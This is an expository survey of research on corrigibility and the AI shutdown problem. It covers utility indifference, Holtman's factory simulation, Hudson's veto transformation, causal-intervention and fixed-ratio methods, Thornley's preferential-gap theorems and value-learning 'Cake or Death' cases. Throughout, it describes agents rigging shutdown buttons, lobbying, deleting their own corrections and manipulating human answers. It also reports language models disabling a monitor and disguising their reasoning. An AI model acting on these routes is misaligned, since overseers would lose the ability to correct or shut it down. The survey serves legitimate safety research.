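These guarantees have drawbacks. Suppose the agent knows that its utility function will change from u to v at noon, and it can either gain 5 by the standard of u now or wait and gain 6 this afternoon. It waits, because it would have gained 6 without the change. In the afternoon it follows v and no longer pursues the 6, so it ends up with neither. It will also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and may dismantle the button if it needs the parts. Armstrong accepts the sacrifice as something indifference requires, and says that designers will have to combine indifference with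 more active measures. Soares and colleagues conclude that such agents still behave as if they held incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

### Three aims that indifference can serve

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, sorted these methods by what a designer wants from them:

- a reward that depends on some event, without a motive to manipulate the event
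- *effective disbelief*, where the agent behaves as if some event could never happen
- a *seamless transition* from one reward function to another, which the agent does not plan around.

In one example, a robot hands out wristbands at a concert venue and later serves drinks. Half the customers are old enough to drink, and the robot can tell correctly from a customer's appearance with probability 2/3. It loses 1 point each time it asks to see identification. A human checks 1% of the customers it doesn't ask, corrects any wrong decision and deducts 1 point for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Its expected score is about 0.50 points per customer if it goes by appearance at the door and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it chooses the second.

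For the first aim, Armstrong and O'Rourke replace the wristband with an event whose probability the robot cannot affect, such as whether the customer would have received a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification.

In a seamless transition, the door and the bar are separate jobs. When the robot moves to the bar, it receives a one-off payment equal to the best it could still have expected from its old reward, minus what it expects from its new one. The payment cancels any gain from extra wristbands. At the door, the robot goes by appearance, and at the bar it serves whoever has a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the payment is unstable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting it, and suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount.

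To create effective disbelief, the designer gives the agent the same constant reward whenever the unwanted event happens. An agent that knows a coin is fair but gets the same reward on heads whatever it staked will bet against heads at any odds, just as someone certain of tails would. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with this constant reward behaves identically to one that is certain the event won't happen, provided the agent cannot change the event's probability. The arm in the coin example breaks this condition because it makes a button press depend on the agent's decision.

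In 2015, Armstrong gave two reasons for changing an agent's utilities rather than its beliefs. "The button will never be pressed" is hard to define in basic terms, and giving false beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable results. With indifference, the agent's forecasts stay accurate, but it still bets as though the button will never be pressed. Suppose an agent with the 2015 correction term is 99% sure that someone will press its button, and a stranger offers it a contract that pays 1 unit if the button isn't pressed and costs 1,000 if it is. Measured by U_N, signing loses about 990 units on average, but it raises v(a) from 10 to 11, so the agent signs. Anyone who knew how the agent worked could use such contracts to take everything it controlled.

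### A car factory with a stop button

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) tests such corrections in a simulation where an agent with perfect foresight runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car it builds before the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 for each one it builds afterwards. Each electric car always earns 1 point. If the agent does not lobby the public, they press the button at the end of the sixth time step. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining effort to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

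Without a correction, the agent lobbies for delay at every level of lobbying power above zero. Adjusting the payoffs by hand stops the lobbying only at a single value. At one level of lobbying power, electric cars must earn exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

Holtman's correction applies when someone presses the button. The agent works out how much reward it could have expected from the current state of the world had it continued under the normal reward function, subtracts what it now expects under the new one, and receives the difference. With this correction, the agent in the test builds petrol cars for six steps, then switches to electric cars when the button is pressed. It does not lobby at any of the tested levels of lobbying power.

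He also ran the 2015 correction term, which calculates from one step before the press, and found two further problems. The agent knows exactly when the press will come, so "given no press" conditions on an event to which it assigns zero probability, and the expectation is undefined. When he removed the condition, the term counted the last action twice. Nine petrol cars are worth 18 by the normal reward and −18 by the new one, so the agent received a bonus of 36 when the button was pressed. The agent values early rewards more than late ones, so it lobbied for an early press when it had enough lobbying power.

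Holtman then simulated the coin and the arm as a gamble that doubles production for one step if the agent wins and stops it if the agent loses, with an arm that presses the button after a loss. He tried winning chances from 30% to 70%. The uncorrected agent gambled only at 70%, because losing would also end petrol production early. The agent with the 2015 term gambled at every level. Holtman's agent refused below 50%, was indifferent at 50% and gambled above it, as someone would if the arm did not exist. It still builds the arm when the odds are good, because building it uses no production in this simulation. If building it used even a little, the agent would take the gamble without the arm. Designers would have to ensure that both pressing and disabling the button always leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

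Holtman's agent still ignores the coming button press when it plans. In one run, it spends its whole sixth step building a faster petrol line that it never uses, although it can predict that the press will come at the end of that step. In another, it fails to stop a process that will destroy its ability to build electric cars, although stopping it would mean giving up only one petrol car. Holtman fixed this second fault by adding a penalty of 10,000 points whenever the agent's prospects after a press would fall below a set minimum.

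His proof that the design is corrigible also assumes that the agent keeps its reward function, and that the world reacts the same way whichever reward function the agent contains. The first assumption failed when a bribe of six petrol cars led the agent to delete its own correction. If the second fails, the agent can build a device that would wreck the factory only if it detected the new reward function inside the agent's core. The device never actually goes off, because the core contains the combined function, but it lowers the amount that the correction subtracts. The agent then gets a larger payment, so it wants the button pressed early. A more complicated version of the correction doesn't need the second assumption.

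### A recent version that lets the agent refuse

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites Soares and colleagues for the claim that nobody has built an agent that is stably indifferent to correction. The closest recent successor to their method is Hudson's transformation. It calculates scores as if the agent refuses every update, and it adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

In the button example, the agent scores 10 + δ if it carries on and accepts, and 9 + δ if it manipulates the press and accepts. These are the earlier totals plus the bonus, but "if the agent refuses" differs from "given that nobody presses". If an arm sends a shutdown request whenever a coin lands tails, refusing the request doesn't change how the coin landed. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent gains nothing by managing the news this way.

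The method assumes that the agent cares only about its immediate score and receives that score after choosing an action but before carrying it out. It also assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. The guarantee that performance doesn't suffer further requires that a given action affect the world in the same way whatever the agent's goal. This would not hold if people trusted a correctable agent more, though Hudson expects that to work in the agent's favour. He criticises a 2020 version of Holtman's method because it struggles when the model of the world includes the agent itself, which his own method allows.

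Hudson tested the idea on three language models with programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. He told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When he also told them they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat on about nine tasks in ten, as expected, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. The experiment shows that models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but Hudson leaves training a language model on it to future work.

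His agent also shares a drawback with the older designs. It has no reason to prepare for a new goal, because it scores its plans as if it will always pursue the old one.

### Why an indifferent agent has no reason to learn

An off-switch may only need the agent not to interfere, but a value learner also has to find things out. *Learning values versus indifference*, another forum post, compares value learning with indifference. An agent that is uncertain about its values has an incentive to learn them and to keep its means of learning, but also to manipulate what it learns, whereas an indifferent agent has none of these incentives.

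The delivery drone example shows both parts of this. A correct delivery is worth 1 at home and 0.4 at the office, and sending a message subtracts 0.1. If the drone is a value learner, asking an honest question is worth more to it than guessing (0.6 against 0.5), but asking the leading question is worth the most (0.9).

Now suppose the drone starts with the "home" function and receives a payment whenever its function changes. If the customer replies "work", the payment raises its expected score from 0.4 back to 1. It then gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 whichever question it asks, so it no longer prefers the leading one. But it gets 1 if it flies home without asking, so it doesn't ask. It will go to the office if the customer happens to say so in time, but it won't give up any score to find out what the customer wants, or to repair the radio that would receive the message.

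*Learning values versus indifference* considers a compromise in which a compensating reward makes the two functions equally easy to satisfy but leaves the agent uncertain between them. For the drone, the designer could add 0.6 to every score on the "work" function. Flying home without asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and either question is worth 0.9, so the drone asks and has no reason to slant the question. But if traffic cuts the value of an office delivery to 0.2, an honest question is worth only 0.8 and a leading one is still worth 0.9, so the drone again has an incentive to manipulate. According to the post, the idea has many problems and its author couldn't get it to work. A comment attributes the difficulty to the agent's expected utility, which changes with its situation and history while the adjustment stays fixed.

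Armstrong proposed keeping the agent indifferent and adding a separate motive to learn. *Proper value learning through indifference* argues that if an AI strongly wants better values, nobody knows how it will pursue them or what it will count as an improvement. A separate component, possibly with an adjustable strength, would give designers closer control over that desire. Armstrong admitted in 2015 that such a motive would destroy the balance that indifference creates, but he thought designers could at least calculate the effect precisely.

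In the drone's case, a bonus of 0.15 for each reply would be enough, since asking would then be worth 1.05. But the drone would get the bonus whether or not the reply was informative. It would still be indifferent between the honest question and the leading one, and it would have a reason to keep sending messages, because each one would gain it more reward than it lost. To do better, the designer has to reward good evidence about the customer's wishes, which means defining good evidence in advance. Armstrong pointed out a related risk, that agents that want to learn their values may avoid someone whose contrary opinion would make them unlearn part of what they have learned.

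Indifference also leaves open which changes the agent should accept. A commenter under *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that the AI wouldn't resist a saboteur or an accident that altered its current values, and that it merely "hold[s] still while values are force-fed to it". The reply was that the AI would receive the compensatory reward only for changes made in an approved way, such as through certain kinds of conversation with certain people, and would resist all others. The designer then has to define those conversations precisely enough to exclude imitations.

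Another commenter defended the approach as a method for an AI at an early stage of development. Ideally, an AI's values would depend on a fact it cannot affect, but nobody yet knows how to define such a fact safely. An input field that the programmers control is much easier to specify. Indifference makes an AI that relies on this field behave in some of the good ways an ideal AI would, while its programmers are still correcting their mistakes.

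## Fixed probabilities, causal interventions and unranked options

With a compensating reward, the agent's calculation still includes its estimate of the chance of a button press, but the reward cancels the estimate's effect. Designers can instead have the agent plan with a probability that its actions can't change.

### Weighting the two functions in a fixed ratio

Arbital describes the simplest version. Until someone presses the button, the agent scores each action a by

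0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a],

whatever the real chance of a press. In the running example, where normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4, carrying on scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. Preventing or causing a press costs 1 unit of normal work and scores 7.75. If shutdown is worth 20, the scores are 12.5 and 11.75, so the agent carries on working either way.

The fixed ratio also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown, which utility indifference removes. Suppose the agent can give up 1 of its 10 units of normal work to make a later shutdown safer, raising the shutdown's value from 4 to 8. Its score rises from 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 to 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 8 = 8.75, so it prepares. An agent with the correction term of Soares and colleagues would compare only 9 with 10 and would not prepare. But the weight on shutdown stays at 0.25 even when a button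 press is almost certain or almost impossible, so the agent with the fixed ratio may prepare far too little or too much.

The method fails once the agent can choose the circumstances in which the button is pressed. In Arbital's example, an asteroid will hit the Earth with a probability of 99%. Suppose U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, while U_S is 4 in both cases. Doing nothing scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75. Building a rocket that cuts the chance of a strike to 50% scores 0.75 × 50 + 1 = 38.5. But the agent could seize the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. "No press" then implies a miss, so the score is 0.75 × 100 + 1 = 76. The agent rigs the button and has no further reason to build the rocket, so the asteroid is as likely to hit as before.

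The agent calculates that rigging the button has cut the chance of a strike to 25%, the fixed weight given to a button press. In the same way, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning. Soares and colleagues called this fault "managing the news". Their corrected agent has it because its score is the same formula with weights of 1 and 0.

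Suppose the delivery drone puts a fixed weight of one half on each of the "home" and "work" functions. The leading text message loses its advantage, because extra "home" replies no longer raise the weight on "home". Suppose also that the customer's street floods on half of all days, and that a home delivery is worth 0 on those days and 1 on the others. An office delivery is always worth 0.4, and a message still subtracts 0.1. An honest question scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.35. If the drone words its messages to get "home" on dry days and "work" on flooded ones, it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6. Half the replies still say "home", so checking only the totals would not reveal the manipulation. A richer stream of evidence would give the agent many more replies to manipulate this way.

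### Looking for a stable action

The figure of 0.25 is arbitrary, and the AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that uses the true probability instead. In the simplified version that Arbital presents first, the agent looks for an action a₀ and a probability q such that a₀ scores best when the chance of a press is treated as fixed at q, and taking a₀ makes the actual chance q. In the running example, carrying on is stable at q = 0.5 because it scores 7, against 6.5 for either kind of manipulation, and leaves the actual chance of a press at 0.5.

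The asteroid example shows that a stable action may not exist. In a version where both utility functions are now worth 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, the agent can leave the button alone, press it only after a hit, or press it only after a miss. If the agent starts with the probability of a press, q, at 0.1, pressing after a hit scores highest, at 0.9 × 100 = 90. But that plan makes a press 99% likely, and at q = 0.99 it scores only 1, while pressing after a miss scores 99. Pressing after a miss makes a press only 1% likely, and at q = 0.01 pressing after a hit is best again.

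Leaving the button alone scores 1 at every value of q, so it is never the best option. Tossing a coin to choose between the two plans also scores 1. It makes the chance of a press exactly 0.5, but a press then carries no information about the asteroid.

### Intervening on the button

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal replaces "given that nobody presses the button" with "if something from outside set the button to unpressed". The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(no press). It cuts a variable off from its usual causes while leaving everything else in place. A barometer reading of "rain" is evidence of rain, but forcing the needle to "rain" tells you nothing about the weather. The agent now scores an action by

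(1 − q) × E[U_N | do(no press); a] + q × E[U_S | do(press); a],

where q is again the chance of a press under the action it settles on.

If something forces the button to stay unpressed, the asteroid still has a 99% chance of hitting, whatever the agent has committed itself to. Both ways of rigging the button therefore score 1, the same as leaving it alone. Building the rocket scores 50, so the agent builds it.

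The intervention also removes the endless switching, as long as the agent may choose at random. Suppose bold work is worth 10 if the agent keeps running and 4 if it is shut down, and it alarms the programmers, who then press the button with probability 0.9. Cautious work is worth 8 either way and lowers that probability to 0.1. Bold work scores better only when q, the probability of a press, is below one third. Neither action is stable, because choosing bold work raises q above one third and choosing cautious work lowers it below one third. But if the agent works boldly about 29% of the time, q is one third and the two actions score the same. Under an intervention, the score of a random mixture is the average of the scores of its parts, which was not true when the agent conditioned on the button.

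The drawback is that the agent ignores real connections between the button and the rest of the world. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it gives the actual world a probability of zero or close to it. Suppose the programmers press the button only when there is a fire, which happens on one day in a hundred. For 0.1 units of work, the agent could prepare a shutdown routine that saves 50 units if the building is burning. The preparation is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. But under an intervention, a press is no evidence of fire, so the agent plans as if most shutdowns happen on days without a fire, though none do. It therefore values the preparation at 0.01 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.005 and skips it.

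This loss is more serious for a value learner. What people say is useful evidence because their wishes and circumstances cause them to say it, and the intervention cuts that link. A household robot that plans this way would prepare for people to say "stop" at random moments rather than because a vase is about to fall. The designer must also choose whether to cut at the person's intention, the spoken word or the robot's recording of it. If the cut is at the recording, the robot can still manipulate what the person wants. Over months of conversation, forcing every remark separately would produce histories that no real person would generate.

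### Two subagents with different assumptions

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell later used interventions without looking for a stable probability. One of their two subagents maximises U_N as if an intervention had set the button to unpressed, and the other maximises U_S as if an intervention had set it to pressed. Each can veto the machine's actions. Neither subagent gains anything from rigging the button to follow the asteroid, and there is no q to calculate.

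Each subagent is certain of the button's state, so it expects to lose nothing if the other takes control in the opposite state. They can still disagree over anything both need before the button's state determines who takes control, such as fuel that could run a factory now or cool a reactor during shutdown. No probability fixes how to share the fuel, so the split depends on how they bargain and what happens if they fail to agree.

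Tampering with the signal is still a concern. So is the number of candidate utility functions, because with evidence about values, each additional candidate would add another veto.

### The premises of Thornley's theorems

A committee in which every member has a veto can prefer one plan to another only if nobody objects, so it leaves many pairs of plans unranked. Thornley's 2024 theorems suggest that leaving some pairs unranked is necessary.

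The first theorem concerns a moment at which the agent can raise the chance of a press, lower it or leave it alone, and can affect nothing else. As Thorstad restates them, its six premises are:

1. How the agent ranks two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
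4. If it is indifferent between two results, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
5. It predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses the prediction to choose now.
6. It is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.

An agent that meets these conditions always manipulates the button in favour of the result it prefers. It treats its three actions as gambles on the same two results at different odds (the fifth premise) and chooses the action most likely to produce the result it prefers (the third premise).

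Giving up the third or fifth premise would make the agent incompetent. The first is easier to give up. In the indifference approach, the designer always sets the value of shutdown equal to that of the best available plan. Shutdown then ranks equal to a plan worth 1 when that is the only plan, but above it when a plan worth 2 is also available. This approach has the faults already described.

Thorstad rejects the sixth premise for cases where a person has asked the agent to shut down, because an agent that respects human preferences would distinguish between obeying a request it has heard and evading it. He adds that designers need to train a specific aversion to tampering only if the agent would otherwise be inclined to ignore such requests, and the theorem doesn't establish that it would be.

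The second theorem keeps the first two premises and adds *completeness*, which means that anyone with no preference between two options must be exactly indifferent between them. A small improvement to either option ends exact indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes, for example, will take whichever comes with an extra penny. But someone who can't decide between living in Lisbon and living in Oslo will probably still be undecided if living in Oslo comes with an extra €10. Philosophers call this second case a *preferential gap*.

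An agent that prefers a better result A2 to a mediocre result A1 cannot be exactly indifferent between B, the result after the shutdown button is pressed, and both of them. If the agent instead has a gap in its preferences between B and each of the other two, it can refuse to pay to move between B and either one and still prefer A2 to A1. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* concludes that the behaviour we want implies such a gap.

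The third theorem, on patience, also keeps the first premise. It assumes that each time step has a numerical score and that in at least one case the agent accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. A useful agent can hardly do without such patience, so completeness is the natural premise to drop.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training an agent to have preferences only between runs in which shutdown comes after the same length of time. The agent can prefer ten paperclips to five in runs of equal length, but it has no preference between any short run and any long one.

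Thornley argues that such an agent won't choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because in practice every action leaves some chance of each length. The agent is therefore choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths. He compares it to a customer who has no favourite ice-cream flavour, gets one by spinning a wheel, and won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Similarly, the agent won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another, a property he calls *neutrality*.

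In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| | Chance of a short run | Clips in a short run | Clips in a long run | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | **1.8** |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, but the neutral agent allows it. The neutral agent compares only runs of the same length, and resisting loses it a clip whether the run is short or long. This works whenever resistance uses resources that the agent could have used for its goal, which Thornley thinks is almost always. One exception is an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the shutdown button. He suggests installing several off-switches so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident.

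Neutrality alone doesn't settle choices in which one action is better for short runs and another is better for long ones. With further conditions, Thornley derives a rule under which the agent adds up its expected utility given each length, ignoring how its action changes the probability of that length. Designers can adjust the relative scales of the utilities for different lengths so that the agent behaves as if each length had a fixed probability of their choosing. Although Thornley's derivation starts from gaps in preference, the resulting rule uses the same kind of fixed ratio as before, applied to the length of the run instead of the button.

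It also has the same weakness. In one of Thornley's cases, the agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if a coin toss goes well. Long runs then more often include a good toss, so their expected utility rises from 2.5 to about 3.3, and the agent builds the robot if the downside is small enough. Thornley argues that such cases are limited because they depend on the agent binding itself beforehand. Once the coin has landed, resisting has only a downside, so the agent won't do it. This gives some protection, but an agent that can write software can easily bind itself.

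A neutral agent can also be reckless. Suppose honest work earns $1 now and theft earns $2, and the agent will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Theft makes early shutdown 99% likely, while work makes it 1% likely. Work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3, but the agent still steals, because theft earns $1 more than work whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

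### Can the gaps last?

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that an agent has a reason to act as if the gaps in its preferences were filled, an effect called *trammelling*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A1 will happen with probability 0.4, A2, which the agent prefers to A1, with probability 0.2, and B, the result after a press, with probability 0.4. The agent could cause a press in half of the cases that would have ended in A1, and prevent one in half of the cases that would have ended in B, so that those end in A2 instead. The probability of A1 falls to 0.2, that of A2 rises to 0.4, and that of B stays at 0.4. The agent has improved its prospects without making a press more or less likely, but it has taken the decision about when to press away from people.

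Thornley replied under the post that trammelling can only fill gaps in an agent's preferences, not reverse existing ones. His agent already prefers allowing shutdown over giving something up to resist it. The post's author was also fairly optimistic, but warned that a new decision rule isn't automatically enough, because the gaps have to show up in the agent's behaviour.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce this behaviour in *Towards shutdownable agents*. Their method runs an agent through the same task 32 times and reduces its reward whenever it repeats a run length. They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this way on 2,048 prompts. They then gave the models 500 prompts of a new kind, in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each run length.

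Training roughly halved the average probability of choosing the delay. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which delay was the most likely choice fell from over half to below 1% for both models. This is encouraging for prompts so unlike the training data, but the theory requires a probability of zero. Models that sample from these probabilities would still give something up to delay shutdown about a quarter of the time. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so was better for every run length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule than neutrality.

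Thorstad thinks the method sacrifices too much performance even when it works. He compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay tax because they would be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores how paying affects the chance of jail. Similarly, a neutral agent won't give up anything to extend its run, even if it could do far more good with the extra time. Thornley replies to a similar case that the tax dodger prefers freedom to jail, while his agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This answers the charge of bad reasoning but doesn't recover the lost performance. For an off-switch, much of that loss is intended, because people can extend the run themselves if they want the extra work.

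To use the idea for value learning, a designer could group histories by the utility function that the evidence ends up supporting, and give the agent preferences only between histories in the same group. Suppose some customers tell the drone where they are without being asked, and a few never answer. Asking then lowers the score by 0.1 in every group, from 1 to 0.9 for "home", from 0.4 to 0.3 for "work", and from 0.5 to 0.4 when the drone never finds out. A neutral drone therefore doesn't ask. Like the indifferent drone, it no longer has a reason to manipulate or to learn.

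Sorting the histories by where the customer really is gives a better result. With equal weights, an honest question scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, flying home without asking scores 1 + 0 = 1, and the leading question scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the drone asks honestly. But the designer then has to define the fact separately from the replies, which is easy for a customer's location and much harder for a person's values.

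## Agents unsure of their values that would rather not ask

When nobody can define the right values separately from the evidence, a designer can build Dewey's value learner, an agent that assigns probabilities to several utility functions and updates them from people's answers. Armstrong showed with a toy case that this agent may prefer not to hear the answers, even though it doesn't know what it should be doing.

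He called the case *Cake or Death*, after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can bake one cake or kill three people. One candidate utility function awards 1 for each cake and the other awards 1 for each death, and the agent gives each function a probability of 0.5. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is right without penalty, and the answer removes its uncertainty.

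### Judging later acts by present values

If the agent doesn't ask, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from a cake and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from three deaths, so it kills three people.

Suppose the agent uses its present values to work out what asking is worth. It knows that it will bake if the programmer says "cake" and kill if the programmer says "death". By its present values, those outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, and it thinks the two answers equally likely. So asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. Killing without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

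Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. The agent uses its present weights instead of those at the end of the history, the same mistake that would have stopped the delivery drone from checking where its customer was. An agent that makes this mistake will generally resist changes to its values.

With Dewey's formula, the agent scores the cake at 1 in the history where the programmer says "cake", and the deaths at 3 in the history where the programmer says "death". The forum post *Cake, or death!* calculates that asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks.

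### Foreseeing the answer

Suppose the agent uses Dewey's formula but has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will certainly bake a cake, which it will value at 1. If it doesn't ask, its weights stay at one half each and it still values three deaths at 1.5. It again prefers not to ask, and kills three people even though it knows the programmer would have said "cake".

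Armstrong calls this the sophisticated version and compares it to plausible deniability. The same fault can make an agent too eager to ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 to get that answer. Armstrong warns that such sacrifices could include serious harm to people.

The fault is now in the learning process, which updates when the agent hears an answer but not when the agent merely knows what the answer would be. A comment on a later post, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, compares the agent to a child who thinks that taking a cookie becomes wrong only when their mother says so. The child knows what she would say, so they take the cookie without asking.

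One reader of *Cake, or death!* suggested that the problem comes from how Armstrong defines a possible world. He treats "the agent doesn't ask" as a single world. If a world instead specifies what would happen under each of the agent's strategies, it includes the answer the programmer would give if asked. The reader thought this would remove the problem, because an agent that can predict the answer would then know which world it is in.

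### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's own remedy is a condition on the learning process. For every utility function U and every action a,

E[P(U) after a] = P(U).

The agent may expect an action to change its probability for U, but not to raise or lower it on average. Asking can move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent thinks the two answers are equally likely. Armstrong calls this condition *conservation of expected ethics*.

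The condition applies to values the Bayesian rule that prevents an agent from biasing what it learns about facts, although for values the designer has to build the rule in. Armstrong also relates the condition to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, roughly that an agent that knows its future probabilities should already hold them. Likewise, an agent that knows its future values should already have them.

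The effect depends on how likely the agent thinks each answer is. In the table, the third column shows an agent whose weights stay at one half each until it hears an answer. The last column shows an agent that meets Armstrong's condition, so its current weights match the answers it expects.

| Chance of hearing "death" | Asking | Not asking, weights fixed at one half | Not asking, condition met |
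|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With fixed weights, the agent avoids asking the question whenever it thinks "death" is less than 25% likely. Under the condition, asking is never worse than not asking, and it is better whenever the agent is unsure of the answer.

The condition doesn't determine what the weights should be. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes 100 people who would answer "cake" and one who would answer "death". Before asking anyone, the AI creates 1,000 more people in any mixture of the two kinds. It also chooses whom to ask. If it asks someone at random, the chance of hearing "death" is about 0.1% if all the new people would answer "cake", and about 91% if they would all answer "death". A rule that treats one person's answer as final therefore breaks the condition. The designer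 needs a rule for how much each answer should count, given that the AI chose both the respondent and the population.

### "The moral option is the hard one"

Armstrong found that the condition fails when a statement combines facts and values. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easy option or one of the other, and it will learn whether cake or death is the easy option before it acts. With weights of one half each on cake and death, it plans to make three of whichever is easy and expects a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

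Now suppose the agent knows that a reliable source would tell it "the moral option is the hard one". The agent avoids the source, because after hearing this it would have to make one of whatever is hard, which is worth 1. If the source were going to say that the moral option is the easy one, listening would be worth 3, and the agent would put great effort into hearing it.

Neither statement favours cake over death. The agent gives each utility function a probability of 0.5 before and after hearing either one, so the condition holds. But the statements change the link between values and facts. Hearing "the moral option is the hard one" lowers the probability that cake is right, given that cake is easy, from 0.5 to 0.

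*Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* describes a version in which the agent has one attempt, which is certain to succeed at the easy task and has a 0.1 probability of succeeding at the hard one. Without further information, the agent picks a task at random and expects a utility of 0.275. Once it hears that the hard task is the moral one, it can't expect more than 0.1, whatever else it learns. The post concludes that the agent would rather manipulate or murder the speaker than be told this.

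Several readers found this hard to accept. One pointed out that an ordinary agent doesn't wish to avoid learning that an action is worth 0.1 when it might have been worth 1, because the action is worth 0.1 whether or not the agent knows it. This is true of an agent with fixed values, but when the Cake or Death agent avoids hearing the sentence, it keeps values by which the easy option still scores well.

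Armstrong's stronger condition applies to every fact X:

E[P(U | X) after a] = P(U | X).

The average is over what the agent might observe after the action if X is true. If the agent knows that listening would reduce the probability of "cake is right, given that cake is easy" to 0, that probability must already be 0. The agent would then choose the hard option whether or not it listened, so it gains nothing by not listening.

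The stronger condition also deals with another weakness of the original. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) lists ways of getting an answer when the two answers are equally likely. The agent can ask casually or emphatically. It can also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite. All of these methods keep the average probability of each answer at one half. Random rewiring has the same value, 2, as an honest question, so the agent has no reason to prefer the question. But given that people would have said "cake" if left alone, an honest question gives "cake" a probability of 1, while the random robot gives it 0.5 on average and the predicting robot gives it 0. At most one of these methods can satisfy the stronger condition, provided that "what people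 would have said" counts as a fact. Later work on unriggable and uninfluenceable learning processes makes this distinction exact.

Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition. He suggested starting with estimates and adjusting them until the equations hold, but was not sure this would work in general or handle extreme values. He also suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful unless designers limited the facts it covers.

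### Restricting the agent's actions

Everitt and Hutter take a different approach, *value reinforcement learning*, in which the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They forbid any action that fails a consistency test.

In one chess example, an agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two possible utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The correct one has probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to a loss, while the other has probability 1/3 and assigns +1. An unrestricted agent loses on purpose and jams its reward sensor at 1. Only the second function assigns 1 to a lost position, so the agent gives that function all the weight. It then values losing at 1 and the neutral position at 0.

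The test compares two predictions for every state s that an action might lead to:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report reward r.
- C(r | s) is the combined probability of the utility functions that give s the value r.

The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r. If the agent loses with a jammed sensor, the sensor is certain to report 1, but the functions that predict 1 have a combined probability of only 1/3, so the test rules out this action. Losing with a working sensor passes the test but scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

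Any action that passes the test also conserves expected ethics. By Bayes's rule, the probability of U after the agent sees r in state s is C(U) C(r | s, U) / C(r | s). The average over the rewards the sensor might report is

Σ_r B(r | s) × C(U) C(r | s, U) / C(r | s) = C(U),

because B(r | s) cancels C(r | s) and the remaining probabilities C(r | s, U) add up to 1. The score of a permitted action then reduces to

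Σ_s B(s | a) Σ_U C(U) U(s).

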